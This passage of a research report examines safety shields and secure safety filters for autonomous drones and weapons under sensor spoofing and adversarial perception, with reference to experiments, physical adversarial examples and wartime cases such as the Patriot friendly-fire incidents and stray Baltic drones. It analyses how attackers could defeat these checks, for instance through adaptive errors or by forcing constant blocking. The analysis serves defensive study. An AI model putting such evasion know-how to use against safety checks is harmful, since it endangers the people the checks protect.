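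Scarbro and Mangal compared the conformal shield with their own on the taxiing task, using perception data from a simulated robot. Those data made the task harder, so the results differ from those in the previous table. They again tuned the errors to cause failures, though not directly against the conformal sets.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% sets | 15.5% | 84% | 0.5% |
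| Conformal, 95% sets | 74.5% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Envelope | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| Single-belief | 56% | 3% | 41% |

With the 99.5 per cent sets, the conformal shield had the lowest failure rate, but only because it stopped most runs. Of the 32 runs it did not stop, 31 failed. With the 95 per cent sets, it stopped no runs, and about three quarters of them failed. The conformal shield uses only the current image and weights every state in the set equally, so it discards information that the belief shields use.

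### Estimated errors and chosen errors

The tuned errors that Scarbro and Mangal call "adversarial" always stay within ranges estimated from data, which describe how often the network misreads ordinary images. Someone deliberately deceiving the network would instead try to change the error rates themselves, for example with a decoy that makes the network give the wrong label almost every time. Scarbro and Mangal acknowledge that error rates can shift after deployment, and aim to guard against this only "to the extent that is feasible".

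In the two-state example, suppose an opponent can make the network produce the same output every time the system is in state 2, although the data put the rate there at 40 per cent at most. The shield calculates a minimum probability for state 1 of 0.538 after the first such output and 0.671 after the second, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so it allows the action. But if Bayes' rule uses the opponent's error rate, the probability of state 1 after two outputs is only between 0.25 and 0.55. Tracking the history helps against ordinary errors, but here it strengthens a wrong estimate, because the shield treats each reading as new evidence even though a decoy that fools a camera once will probably fool it again.

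Second, the simulated attacker could not adapt. The researchers tuned one pattern of error rates against the envelope shield, kept it fixed throughout each run, and reused it against the other shields. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker who controls a victim's observations faces an ordinary planning problem, and so can efficiently compute or learn the best false reading for each situation. The game attacks relied on the same simplification, and a fixed shield does not remove it, because the attacker can treat the policy and the shield as a single victim.

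The envelope shield's proof covers error rates that change at every step, as long as they stay within the estimated ranges. Scarbro and Mangal did not test an attacker who changes the rates this way, because doing so would have favoured their own shield in the comparison. Their search for harmful errors was also small, with ten rounds of ten candidates and five runs for each candidate. At thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95, the envelope shield failed less often under the tuned errors than under random ones. The 27 per cent failure rate is therefore better evidence of how the shield performs under ordinary perception errors than of how it would perform against an attacker.

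### Disabling a system by making it cautious

An opponent who cannot make the perception system's output misleading may still be able to make it uninformative. In the two-state example, an output that is equally likely in both states leaves the minimum probability of state 1 at 0.4, so the action stays blocked. An opponent who can keep every useful action blocked has disabled the system without making it unsafe.

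In Scarbro and Mangal's other simulations, how often a shield got stuck depended strongly on what the sensors revealed. In a pole-balancing task where each observation almost identifies the state, none of the shields they could run got stuck. In a grid with 50 states but only three different observations, the envelope shield failed in 7.5 per cent of runs and got stuck in 78.5 per cent. An enemy who hides or imitates objects could push a weapon towards the second situation.

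For most engagement limits, a blocked weapon is the better outcome. Holding fire doesn't violate a rule about what the weapon may attack, so the shield always has at least one safe action available. But holding fire could have serious military consequences, such as an air-defence gun letting a missile through. Limits on movement are harder to satisfy, since an aircraft can't simply stop in the air. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to prove in advance that a shield will have a safe action available in every state.

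Without such a proof, the designers have to decide what happens when no action is safe enough. Scarbro, Imrie and their co-authors suggest taking another reading, halting or alerting a human operator, but they did not test these options. Pranger and Könighofer's tool instead allows the least risky actions, even if their risk is above the threshold. This lets a learner keep acting during training. In a weapon, however, an opponent could make the shield allow an unacceptable action by manoeuvring the system into a state with no acceptable one. A fixed fallback, such as holding fire, would avoid this.

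Frequent blocking may also tempt operators to relax the shield. In the taxiing simulation with tuned errors, lowering the envelope shield's threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 cut the share of stuck runs from 34.5 to 9.5 per cent. It also raised the share of failures from 27 to 35 per cent and reduced the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps from 36 to 4 per cent. An armed force whose shield often blocked its weapons from firing would face the same choice between frequent blocking and weaker safety, and an enemy could trigger the blocking in the hope that the force would lower the threshold.

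## Proofs and flight experiments on safety filters with attacked sensors

Shields suit decisions with a few options, such as whether to fire. A drone's movement command sets a speed and direction, which can take any value within a range. Blocking the command may be no safer than carrying it out, so a safety filter adjusts it instead. Like a shield, the filter depends on an accurate estimate of the system's state. Since 2024, researchers have designed filters for systems in which an attacker controls some of the sensors, and have tested one of these filters in flight.

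### How a filter keeps a drone inside a boundary

Suppose a drone must stay inside a square that extends 3 metres from its centre in each direction. The permitted positions are called the safe set. Designers can describe the right-hand limit of this set with the function h(x) = 3 − x, where x is the drone's position in metres to the right of the centre. The function gives the distance to that edge, and is positive inside it, zero on it and negative outside it.

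The filter requires every command to satisfy a barrier condition:

h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x),

where x′ is the position at the next step and γ is a fixed number between zero and one. The remaining distance may shrink by at most a fraction γ per step, so it can approach zero but never drop below it. If γ is 0.05 and the filter runs 20 times a second, a drone 1 metre from the boundary may approach it at up to 1 metre per second, and a drone half a metre away at up to half a metre per second. A drone that is already outside must reduce its distance from the boundary by at least 5 per cent per step.

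If u_p is the policy's command, the filter finds the command u that solves

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to the barrier condition on all four sides.

If the policy orders 2 metres per second towards the boundary from half a metre away, the filter cuts this to half a metre per second and leaves any sideways motion alone. A command that already satisfies the condition passes unchanged. As with a shield, the guarantee holds for any policy. (A real drone takes time to reach a commanded speed, so a working filter uses a model that includes the delay.)

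If the position reading is 1 metre too far to the left, the filter stops the drone when the reading reaches 3 metres, but the drone is actually at 4 metres. A reading stuck near the centre is worse, because the drone never appears to approach the boundary and the filter never intervenes. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARMOR* that shields and barrier functions share this weakness. Spoofing can also cause a series of small deviations that each look safe but add up to a dangerous path.

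### Finding every state the drone could be in

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that does not rely on any particular sensor being uncompromised. The designers choose s and assume that an attacker controls at most s of the p sensors. The attacker can replace those sensors' readings with any values but cannot switch to different sensors later. The filter works in four steps.

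1. It keeps a short record of recent readings and commands.
2. It forms every possible group of p − s sensors. For each group, it looks for a starting state that would have produced all the group's readings, given the commands and a model of the drone's motion.
3. It carries each such state forward to the present. The results are the plausible states.
4. It chooses the command closest to the policy's that satisfies the barrier condition for every plausible state.

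At least one group contains only unattacked sensors, so the true state is always among the plausible states. The shields that track possible states lack this protection, because a single impossible reading can make them discard the true state.

Suppose one sensor puts the drone 1.5 metres to the right of the centre, another puts it at 2.5 metres, and at most one sensor is false. The drone could be at either position. With the numbers used above, it may move right at up to 1.5 metres per second if it is at 1.5 metres, but only at 0.5 if it is at 2.5 metres, so the filter allows 0.5. Averaging the readings would allow 1 metre per second, and the drone would end up half a metre outside its permitted area if the higher reading were true. The filter prevents this, but if the lower reading is true and the gap persists, the drone can't use the last metre of that area.

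### How much redundancy the filter needs

A system is observable if its commands and its sensor readings over a short period determine its state. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) analysed how many states remain plausible when an attacker falsifies the readings of up to s sensors. If the system stays observable after losing any s sensors, the number is finite. Otherwise it can be infinite, and some attacks are impossible to detect. If the system stays observable after losing any 2s sensors, only the true state remains plausible.

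The last result has a short proof. A state is plausible only if it matches the readings of p − s sensors, and the attacker controls at most s of those. At least p − 2s of them are not attacked, so their readings also match the true state. If every set of p − 2s sensors is enough to determine the state, the plausible state must be the true one.

A drone with two position readings on each axis can lose one but not both, so a single attack can leave two possible positions. A third independent reading on each axis would show which reading is false.

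The 2024 paper also gives conditions under which designers can guarantee in advance that a vehicle stays within a limit, whatever the attacker does. In its example, the vehicle has two readings of its position and two of its speed on each axis, and one of the eight readings is false. The conditions cover a speed limit but not a position boundary. When the speed readings are in doubt, the filter can calculate the speed from changes in position. But it cannot work out the vehicle's starting position from speed readings, so a false position reading could be wrong by any distance. In a simulation with three of the eight readings false, Tan and colleagues' filter could not tell which of four plausible states was true, but it kept the vehicle inside its boundary by choosing commands that were safe for all four.

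Honest sensors are also slightly inaccurate. The flight-tested filter assumes that their errors never exceed a fixed limit, d_max. Each plausible state then becomes a small region, whose radius is at most

‖A‖ˡ (d_max + d_Γ) / m.

Here d_Γ is the smallest sensor error that would reconcile the readings in a group, m measures how strongly a change of state shows up in those readings, and ‖A‖ˡ limits how much an error can grow over the l steps of the record. The filter rejects a group if d_Γ is larger than d_max, and otherwise adds a safety margin based on the radius. The filter may reject the honest group and lose the true state if designers set d_max too low, but a value that is too high leaves more false states plausible and increases the margins.

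### When no command is safe

The safety proof assumes that at every step some command satisfies the barrier condition for all plausible states. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally hard to verify, and that some attacks leave the system at risk whatever command it receives. For example, one plausible position might be just inside the right edge of the square and another far outside the left edge. The left position requires a fast move to the right, which would carry the drone over the right edge if it is actually at the right position.

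In the experiments, the filter commanded zero velocity whenever it found no acceptable command. Hovering is a cautious choice for a small drone, but the proof does not cover it.

A limit on firing avoids this problem, because a weapon can always hold fire. Designers could let a weapon fire only when every plausible position of the weapon and the target is inside the permitted area. An enemy who controlled no more than the assumed number of sensors could then stop the weapon from firing but could not make it fire outside that area.

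### Simulations and flights

Tan and colleagues tested the filter in a detailed simulation and on a real four-rotor drone flying in a horizontal plane. A conventional controller, not a learned policy, sent the drone repeatedly round the four corners of a square. The corners were 0.3 metres inside the boundary in simulation and 0.2 metres in the flights. The filter received eight readings, two for each position coordinate and each speed, and assumed that at most one was false.

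Each test began with an ordinary safety filter and unaltered sensor readings. The researchers then falsified one position reading and later switched on the secure filter while the attack continued.

| Change to the position reading | Ordinary filter, simulation | Ordinary filter, flight | After switching to the secure filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at one value | Drone left the area | Drone left the area | Returned and stayed inside |
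| Random noise added | Stayed inside | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |
| Multiplied by a constant | Drone left the area | Drone left the area | Returned and stayed inside |
| Shifted by a constant | Stayed inside | Drone left the area | Stayed inside in simulation; returned in flight |

The shift was larger in the flight than in the simulation, which probably explains the different results. In that flight, the secure filter also kept the drone further from the boundary on one side, so the drone lost some of its permitted area, as in the example with two readings.

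The ordinary filter failed in five of the eight tests, and the secure filter corrected the failure each time. But the secure filter was off when each attack began, so these tests mainly show that it can bring a drone back and then keep it inside. The claim that it would have prevented the drone from leaving depends on the proof.

The drone carried two flight controllers, each with its own satellite receiver and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. But in the reported flights, the researchers did not use the second set of readings and instead copied the first set and altered the copy in software. Two real receivers would disagree slightly even without an attack, so the flights did not test whether the filter can tell ordinary disagreement from an attack. The false data also did not reach the flight controller that carried out the speed commands, but a false satellite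 signal might. Tan and colleagues leave tests with independent sensors and physical attacks to future work.

It is also unclear how many readings a real attack would falsify. The guarantee allows only one false reading, but the filter's readings come from programs that combine several sensors, so one false satellite signal could distort both position and speed. Two satellite receivers on the same drone could also accept the same false signal. Their readings would then agree, and nothing would cause the filter to account for any other position.

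### Different sensors and faster calculations

A system can get redundancy from sensors that measure different things. In *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) extended the method to more complicated equations of motion and simulated a vehicle with five sensors. Two measured its position, one along each axis; two measured its distance and direction from a fixed point; and one measured its heading. Any three were enough to determine its state, except when it stood still or moved exactly along one axis. When two sensors were falsified, the secure filter kept the vehicle inside its permitted strip. Without the filter, the vehicle left the strip while its remote controller received only the false readings, which showed a normal course.

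The same work doesn't need to assume that a safe command exists if the remaining sensors still determine the system's state after any 2s are lost, and if the model and the readings from the unattacked sensors are exact. Only the true state is then plausible, and a valid barrier function guarantees a safe command for any single state. If the model has small errors, the proof must again assume that a safe command exists.

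Checking every group of sensors becomes slow as the number of sensors grows. There are eight groups to check with eight sensors and one attacked, but 462 with eleven sensors and five attacked. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, avoid most of this work by splitting the system's motion into independent components. For each component, their filter keeps the values that enough sensors support. It then prepares for the worst combination of those values, even if that combination is impossible. In a simulation with five of eleven sensors compromised, the faster filter kept the system safe but changed the original commands more than the exact filter did. Tan and colleagues chose systems in which a safe command always existed and left out sensor noise.

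Other researchers have studied stealthy attacks that can deactivate safety filters, but Tan and colleagues note that the attacker in that work must corrupt every sensor at once.

### Protecting a single camera

A system with only one camera has no second reading to check the first against. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) instead assumes that the attacker can change each pixel only by a small, known amount. The software calculates the range of positions the neural network could produce from any image within that limit, then widens the range to account for the network's ordinary error. The filter allows a command only if it is safe for every position in the range.

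Rober and colleagues tested the safety filter on a simulated aircraft that estimates its position on a runway from camera images. An attack on the images steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the filter kept the aircraft on it. For a few metres, the range of possible positions extended past the runway's edge, and the filter responded with the sharpest available turn back. The researchers simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the images, and all stayed on the runway.

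The proof requires a single steering direction that is safe for every possible position near the edge, and the software has to check for one while the aircraft is moving. The proof also assumes a limit on the attack, which an object placed in front of the camera can easily exceed.

In another simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. The attack caused larger errors when most landmarks lay along one line, because their readings gave little information about movement across that line. Adding sensors therefore helps less when they all measure nearly the same thing.

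### Learned guards

Some drone defences learn to recognise the effects of an attack instead of calculating which states are possible. In *ARMOR*, one neural network learns to describe the drone's state using information about which sensor is under attack and how large the false signal is. A second network learns to produce the same description from recent sensor readings alone, and the drone's policy acts on that description. Dash and colleagues report that this works better than conventional methods and generalises better to attacks outside the training data.

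*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) presents a method that switches between several policies, most of them trained against hostile interference of different strengths. In simulations with moving obstacles and false observations, it produced about 5 per cent more conflict-free flights than adversarial training and about 10 per cent more than another robust method. That may be a useful improvement in reliability, but it doesn't establish that any limit will hold.

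An attacker might also change a command after the policy has issued it. A filter that acts before the change cannot correct it, even with perfect sensor data. *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) places a small neural network just before the motors to correct altered commands. In simulation, when the attack changed one of four command values, drones completed an average of 95 per cent of missions with ASGARD and about 50 per cent with ARMOR, which was designed for sensor attacks. When the attack changed all four, they completed 67 per cent with ASGARD and none with ARMOR.

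Salehi and Pattabiraman count leaving the valid flight volume as a crash, so their crash rate is the closest measure here of how often a drone breaks an area limit. ASGARD had no crashes when one value was changed and a 10 per cent crash rate when all four were. Crash rates reached 18 per cent in further tests on kinds of altered command that were missing from training. These results make learned guards promising for completing missions but too unreliable to enforce a strict limit alone. The guards also rely on sensors that have not been attacked, so a drone facing attacks on both its commands and its sensors would need another defence.

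### From position to target identity

Redundancy works well for position and speed because speed is the rate at which position changes, and the drone responds predictably to its own commands. A false position reading therefore has to fit the drone's movements as well as the readings from other sensors. The operator can set the boundary's coordinates before launch, and false sensor signals do not change them.

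No public study found so far applies a comparable filter to target identity, so what such a filter would need has to be inferred. A camera, a heat sensor and a radar may all measure a decoy accurately and still support the wrong label. The assumption that an enemy controls at most s sensors then gives little protection, because one decoy can mislead all of them. Two recognisers trained on similar pictures would add even less protection, because they would probably make many of the same mistakes.

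Extra sensors also cannot help when a target, such as a lorry carrying ammunition, differs from a civilian object only in its use. That use is unobservable in the filter proofs' sense, so both possibilities remain plausible however many similar sensors the designers add.

A comparable check would need sources of evidence that a single deception could not affect at once, and a justified limit on how many of those sources an enemy could deceive. Different physical measurements could help establish what type of object is present. Establishing how the object is being used would require other evidence, such as surveillance of where a lorry was loaded or reliable reports about who occupies a building. The weapon would then attack only if every identity consistent with the evidence were a lawful target.

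## Physical demonstrations and wartime records of deceived sensors and weapons

Researchers have fooled real cameras with printed objects and altered road signs, and armed forces have deceived each other's air defences and disrupted each other's drones. In these cases the interference reached a real sensor, whereas most of the simulated attackers wrote false readings directly into a policy's observations. Outsiders rarely see what a weapon's sensors and software recorded in wartime, so the cause of a failure is often disputed.

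### A turtle labelled as a rifle

The best-known physical demonstration is a 3D-printed turtle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues gave the turtle a surface designed to mislead one image classifier, a program that assigns a single label to a whole picture. They did the same with a baseball, then photographed each object 100 times from a wide range of viewpoints.

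| Printed object | Intended wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% (rifle) | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% (espresso) | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time. The researchers picked the two wrong labels at random, so the result doesn't depend on any likeness between turtles and rifles. The turtle showed that a single object can mislead a classifier from almost any angle. Earlier attacks of this kind often failed once the camera moved, which had suggested that real systems might not be at risk.

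The conditions favoured the attack. Athalye and colleagues had full access to the classifier, designed both objects to fool it and tested the photographs on that classifier alone. The classifier was a standard research model that labels 78 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly. In simulation, 200 virtual objects made the same way received the intended wrong label in 83 per cent of views on average, but some did far worse. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how an object designed for one classifier would perform against a newer one, or against a weapon's recogniser that an enemy cannot inspect.

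The turtle is relevant to engagement limits because the classifier labeled a harmless object as a weapon. Most military decoys instead draw fire to something worthless. Legal scholars have since based a fictional case about a sentry gun on this error.

### Road signs and satellite signals

Tests on vehicles come closer to a weapon's situation, because the camera is moving and the software acts on the images. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes one in which researchers slightly altered a 35 mph speed-limit sign, and a Tesla in self-driving mode misread it and accelerated to 85 mph. In another experiment, a trivial change that would mislead no person made an image-recognition system mistake an apple for an iPod.

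Such successes don't carry over reliably from one system to another. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale test of published sign attacks on commercial driving systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, but success rates across all the systems were much lower than researchers had expected from experiments on academic models.

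One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they detect. To hide a sign, an attacker presumably has to fool the recogniser throughout the approach, since one correct reading is enough to store it. The same memory could help an attacker plant a false sign, because the system may also store a single wrong reading. A weapon that tracks a target after classifying it could likewise be harder to hide from and easier to deceive with a false target.

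Newer research models remain vulnerable in at least some conditions. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes tests of altered signs on four recognition models at several distances and angles. All four read the unaltered signs correctly under the same conditions, so the alterations caused the errors. Some attacks failed and only lowered the model's confidence. The researchers printed the signs on A4 paper, much smaller than real road signs, so the distances don't translate directly to a road, let alone to a drone's view from the air.

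False satellite signals can misdirect a drone even if it has no learned component. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin sent such signals to a small helicopter drone in an authorised outdoor test. The drone dropped towards the ground until a safety pilot took over. Its autopilot had responded appropriately to a false position, so a better-trained policy would have made no difference.

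### Military cases

The cases below are among the best documented, though the quality of the evidence varies widely. No public account attributes any of them to a learned component.

| Case | Adversary's part | Engagement limit | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian air defences, 1982 | Established: Israel sent drones to draw out radar signals | Not broken | Crews switched on their radars |
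| Patriot batteries, 2003 | None found | Broken in fact, though the software's classification allowed the shots | Crews fired |
| RQ-170 drone, 2011 | Disputed | Not applicable, as the drone was unarmed | Remote pilots lost control |
| Drones in Finland, spring 2026 | Jamming established, intent not | Armed drones crossed a border they were not meant to cross | Probably set the routes before launch |
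| Auvere power plant, March 2026 | Not established | A drone damaged a civilian power plant in a country outside the war | Not known |

### Drones over the Bekaa Valley

In June 1982 Israel attacked Syrian surface-to-air missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002), which draws on interviews with Israeli air force commander David Ivry, Israel first sent in remotely piloted drones so that the batteries would turn on their radars. Israeli jets then destroyed the batteries with missiles that home in on radar signals. The magazine's account doesn't include the Syrian fire at the drones that retellings often describe. It reports that all 19 batteries were destroyed within two hours, while The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* reports that 15 of the 19 were destroyed and adds that the details remain classified.

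The deception led Syrian crews to expose their batteries, but not to attack anything they shouldn't have. Israel's preparation is more relevant to learned weapons. According to the magazine, Israeli drones had probed the batteries before the war to learn how they operated, and aircrews had rehearsed for months against dummy sites in the desert. Provoking the real system and building a stand-in for it gave Israel a modest version of the practice that the game attackers needed. Probing flights could never supply a million training games, but they might be enough to find a plan of attack that a person can understand, like the ring attack in Go.

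### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Syrian commanders had called their own fighters back to base, so their batteries could treat anything in the air as hostile. US and allied Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 could not make that assumption, because the air traffic was mostly friendly. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while the batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot batteries. In two, the batteries shot down coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. In the third, a US pilot mistook a battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against missiles that home in on radar, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. The software classified one of the downed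 aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile, both categories that crews were allowed to attack.

In both cases a false picture of the situation caused the violation, without any reported enemy deception. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) summarises the US military's investigation into the downing of the British Tornado. A transponder that should have identified the jet as friendly had failed, and the crew that shot it down believed it was acting in self-defence. The investigators found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and found no negligence.

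Others doubted that a faulty transponder was the whole explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* treats three separate transponder faults as unlikely and reports the physicist Theodore Postol's suggestion that the Patriot system might have misinterpreted the identification signals. The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, but that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes.

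Human operators were involved in these decisions but did not prevent the errors. The operating procedure was largely automatic and the army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. The AI Incident Database, which archives The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), records that the US Navy pilot died after someone approved the shot. Human approval is a weak safeguard when the approver has only the software's classification to go on. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

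The Board also noted that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. Two wrong firings in that many observations is a failure rate of one in a million or less, far lower than any rate the learned policies and shields achieved in the experiments. The two firings still killed three people in 30 days, and an enemy able to cause such errors on purpose would not have to wait for them to happen by chance.

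### The lost RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran obtained an RQ-170, an unarmed US stealth reconnaissance drone, and later showed it mostly undamaged on television. The cause of its loss is still disputed.

Iran's accounts of how the drone was lost changed. Some early Iranian reports said it was shot down, and a military official then said that an electronic warfare unit had taken control of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011). The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* quotes an unnamed engineer who claimed that Iran had diverted the aircraft. A senior US official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone* reports that General Norton Schwartz, the chief of staff of the US Air Force, said the service knew the cause and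 that Iran had nothing to do with it, but would not release the details.

Schwartz spoke on the record, so his account deserves more weight than the anonymous engineer's. But US officials who blamed a malfunction could not explain how Iran had acquired the drone intact, and an unnamed official cited by the Washington Free Beacon pointed to US reports that false satellite signals had misled the drone. Each government had an obvious reason to prefer its own version. If Iran's claim is true, the incident shows that an enemy could divert an advanced military drone, but it is still not a case of a weapon breaking a limit on the use of force.

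### Armed drones over the Baltic in 2026

Stray drones in northern Europe are a closer example. In 2026 Ukraine repeatedly attacked Russian ports and refineries near the Gulf of Finland with explosive drones, some of which ended up in Finland, Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania. Russia and Ukraine both widely use equipment that jams or spoofs navigation signals.

Finland has made the firmest finding. Its border guard concluded that strong jamming of satellite navigation, combined with the weather, had diverted the drones that came down there in spring, and that they had not been aimed at Finland, according to Internazionale's *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* (2026). Kaleva's *Syyttäjä lopetti Suomeen keväällä pudonneiden droonien esitutkinnat* (2026) reports that the prosecutor closed the investigations, although police said this did not mean the drones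 had entered Finnish airspace lawfully.

This finding shows that the drones were interfered with, but not that anyone intended to send them to Finland. Jamming around a port disrupts every drone in range, and where they drift afterwards may be a side effect. Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) reports competing explanations. Ukraine's foreign ministry said it had intelligence that Russia was deliberately directing drones towards the Baltic states. A Ukrainian military source said investigators were still trying to determine how Russia was doing it. A senior Swedish military source said Ukraine was deliberately flying drones close to the border, knowing that Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine denied this.

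*Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that, by December, 39 drones had entered Estonian airspace and six had fallen in the country. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, compared this with the thousands that had attacked targets in nearby parts of Russia, so at most about 2 per cent strayed into Estonia. He said possible causes were human or technical errors in setting routes, Russian electronic interference and air-defence fire. One drone reached Estonia on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia, for reasons that were not confirmed. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones entered Baltic airspace that night.

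Most of the drones did no damage. In May, however, one hit an empty oil tank in Rezekne, Latvia, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). In October another crashed in Lithuania and damaged a moving car, whose occupant was unharmed. Ukraine apologised and said that Russian electronic warfare may have diverted the drone, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026). Ukrainian interference apparently also diverted a Russian drone that NATO jets shot down over Lithuania in September, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026).

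A national border is in effect a limit on area, and armed drones crossed this border dozens of times. They were probably not autonomous weapons in the ICRC's sense, since attack drones of this kind typically follow coordinates and waypoints that people enter before launch. But a weapon running a learned policy would have the same weakness if it used the same satellite signals. Designers could make a weapon disarm itself when it loses its position, but that would not help against spoofing, which gives the weapon a false position. According to DW, Estonia's military reported both spoofing and jamming on the day in May when a NATO jet shot down a stray drone.

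The public evidence doesn't show whether the drone hit the oil tank by chance or because it recognized the tank as a target. Ukraine was sending drones against Russian oil facilities, and some Ukrainian drones use learned recognition in the last stretch of flight, so a diverted drone might have found a tank in the wrong country that matched its target profile. No report says that this drone carried such software.

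### Why the causes stay uncertain

An investigation did not confirm the first explanations for the drone that hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant on 25 March. That day, ERR News' *EDF commander* linked it to a Ukrainian attack on the port of Ust-Luga, less than 50 kilometres away. OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026) said Russian electronic warfare had probably sent it off course. Prosecutors closed the case after seven months without establishing the drone's origin or exactly what had happened, because the explosion had destroyed too much of it. They found no grounds to suspect a deliberate attack on Estonia, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). In December, Herem still included the Auvere strike in his list of Ukrainian drones.

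Investigators also have trouble establishing more basic facts, such as the type of drone. The Finnish air force first identified one of the fallen drones as an AN-196, which has a wingspan of 6.7 metres, but Defence24 reports that later findings showed the drones were a smaller type with a shorter range.

Ordinary mistakes can look like deception to outsiders. In mid-May, Helsinki's airport closed for several hours because of a drone threat. European Pravda's *Finland issued drone threat alert in May due to mistake by Ukraine* (2026) cites sources who said Ukraine had warned Finland that it had accidentally directed explosive drones that way, possibly because of an error in programming their routes. The drones never reached Finnish airspace. If one had crashed there without the warning, people would naturally have suspected Russian interference.

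Recognition software also makes strange errors when no adversary is trying to deceive it. Popular Science describes a 2020 sales demonstration in which an executive praised a targeting algorithm for telling military vehicles from civilian ones, while the video marked a walking person and a tree as identical targets. Press reports link the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and no enemy deception has been reported.

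The opposite mistake, taking a deception for an ordinary error, is probably common too, because both sides have reasons to keep a successful deception secret. The attacker wants to use the method again, and the victim doesn't want to confirm that it works. The full Patriot report is classified, and the US Air Force has not released its explanation of the RQ-170. The Baltic cases became public because the drones came down in countries outside the war, where prosecutors investigate and ministers answer questions. Drones that went astray over Russia or Ukraine left no comparable record.

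Learned components would make the cause of a failure harder to establish. To tell whether a weapon misjudged the situation or chose the wrong action, investigators need to know the true situation, the weapon's estimate of it and the action its policy chose. They may learn the true situation from wreckage, but seldom the estimate or the chosen action, and if the weapon explodes on impact, its records survive only if it has already transmitted them. Even with complete records, investigators may not be able to explain a neural network's output. Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research told Popular Science that soldiers acting on a system's faulty assessment would not necessarily know that it was wrong, or have time to check.

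An enemy who tricked a weapon controlled by a learned policy into attacking civilians might also want the weapon's owner to be blamed. If the deception worked, the public record would probably list the strike as a targeting error.

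## Military test programmes and official rules on learned control and adversary interference

Test programmes avoid much of the uncertainty of wartime failures because engineers can log every input and output, but governments do not publish most of these records. The fullest public account found so far of a learned controller flying a combat aircraft under safety rules is about the X-62A, a modified US F-16.

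### The X-62A flights

In December 2022, developers in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme on automating dogfights, loaded AI agents into the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California and flew it over several days (DARPA, *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). In September 2023, an agent flew its first mock dogfights against a standard F-16 flown by a human pilot. Such flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE* page.

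The agents learned mostly by practice. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they ran "billions" of simulations under varied conditions and rules of engagement instead of studying reports of human pilots' fights. This training makes the X-62A one of the publicly documented military systems most similar to the policies in the game experiments.

DefenseScoop (2024) quotes a programme update listing the rules the team trained and tested the agents to obey. The agents had to keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can safely perform, and avoid collisions with the ground and other aircraft. They also had to follow the training rules for mock combat, respect weapons engagement zones and shoot only with a clear avenue of fire. The last two are engagement limits in the sense used so far, although the combat was mock. A clear avenue of fire depends on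 where everyone else is, whereas the agents could check the flight envelope from the aircraft's own instruments.

According to the same update, the team did this work "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy". The evidence that the agents obeyed the rules therefore comes from training and testing, not from proofs like those for shields and safety filters.

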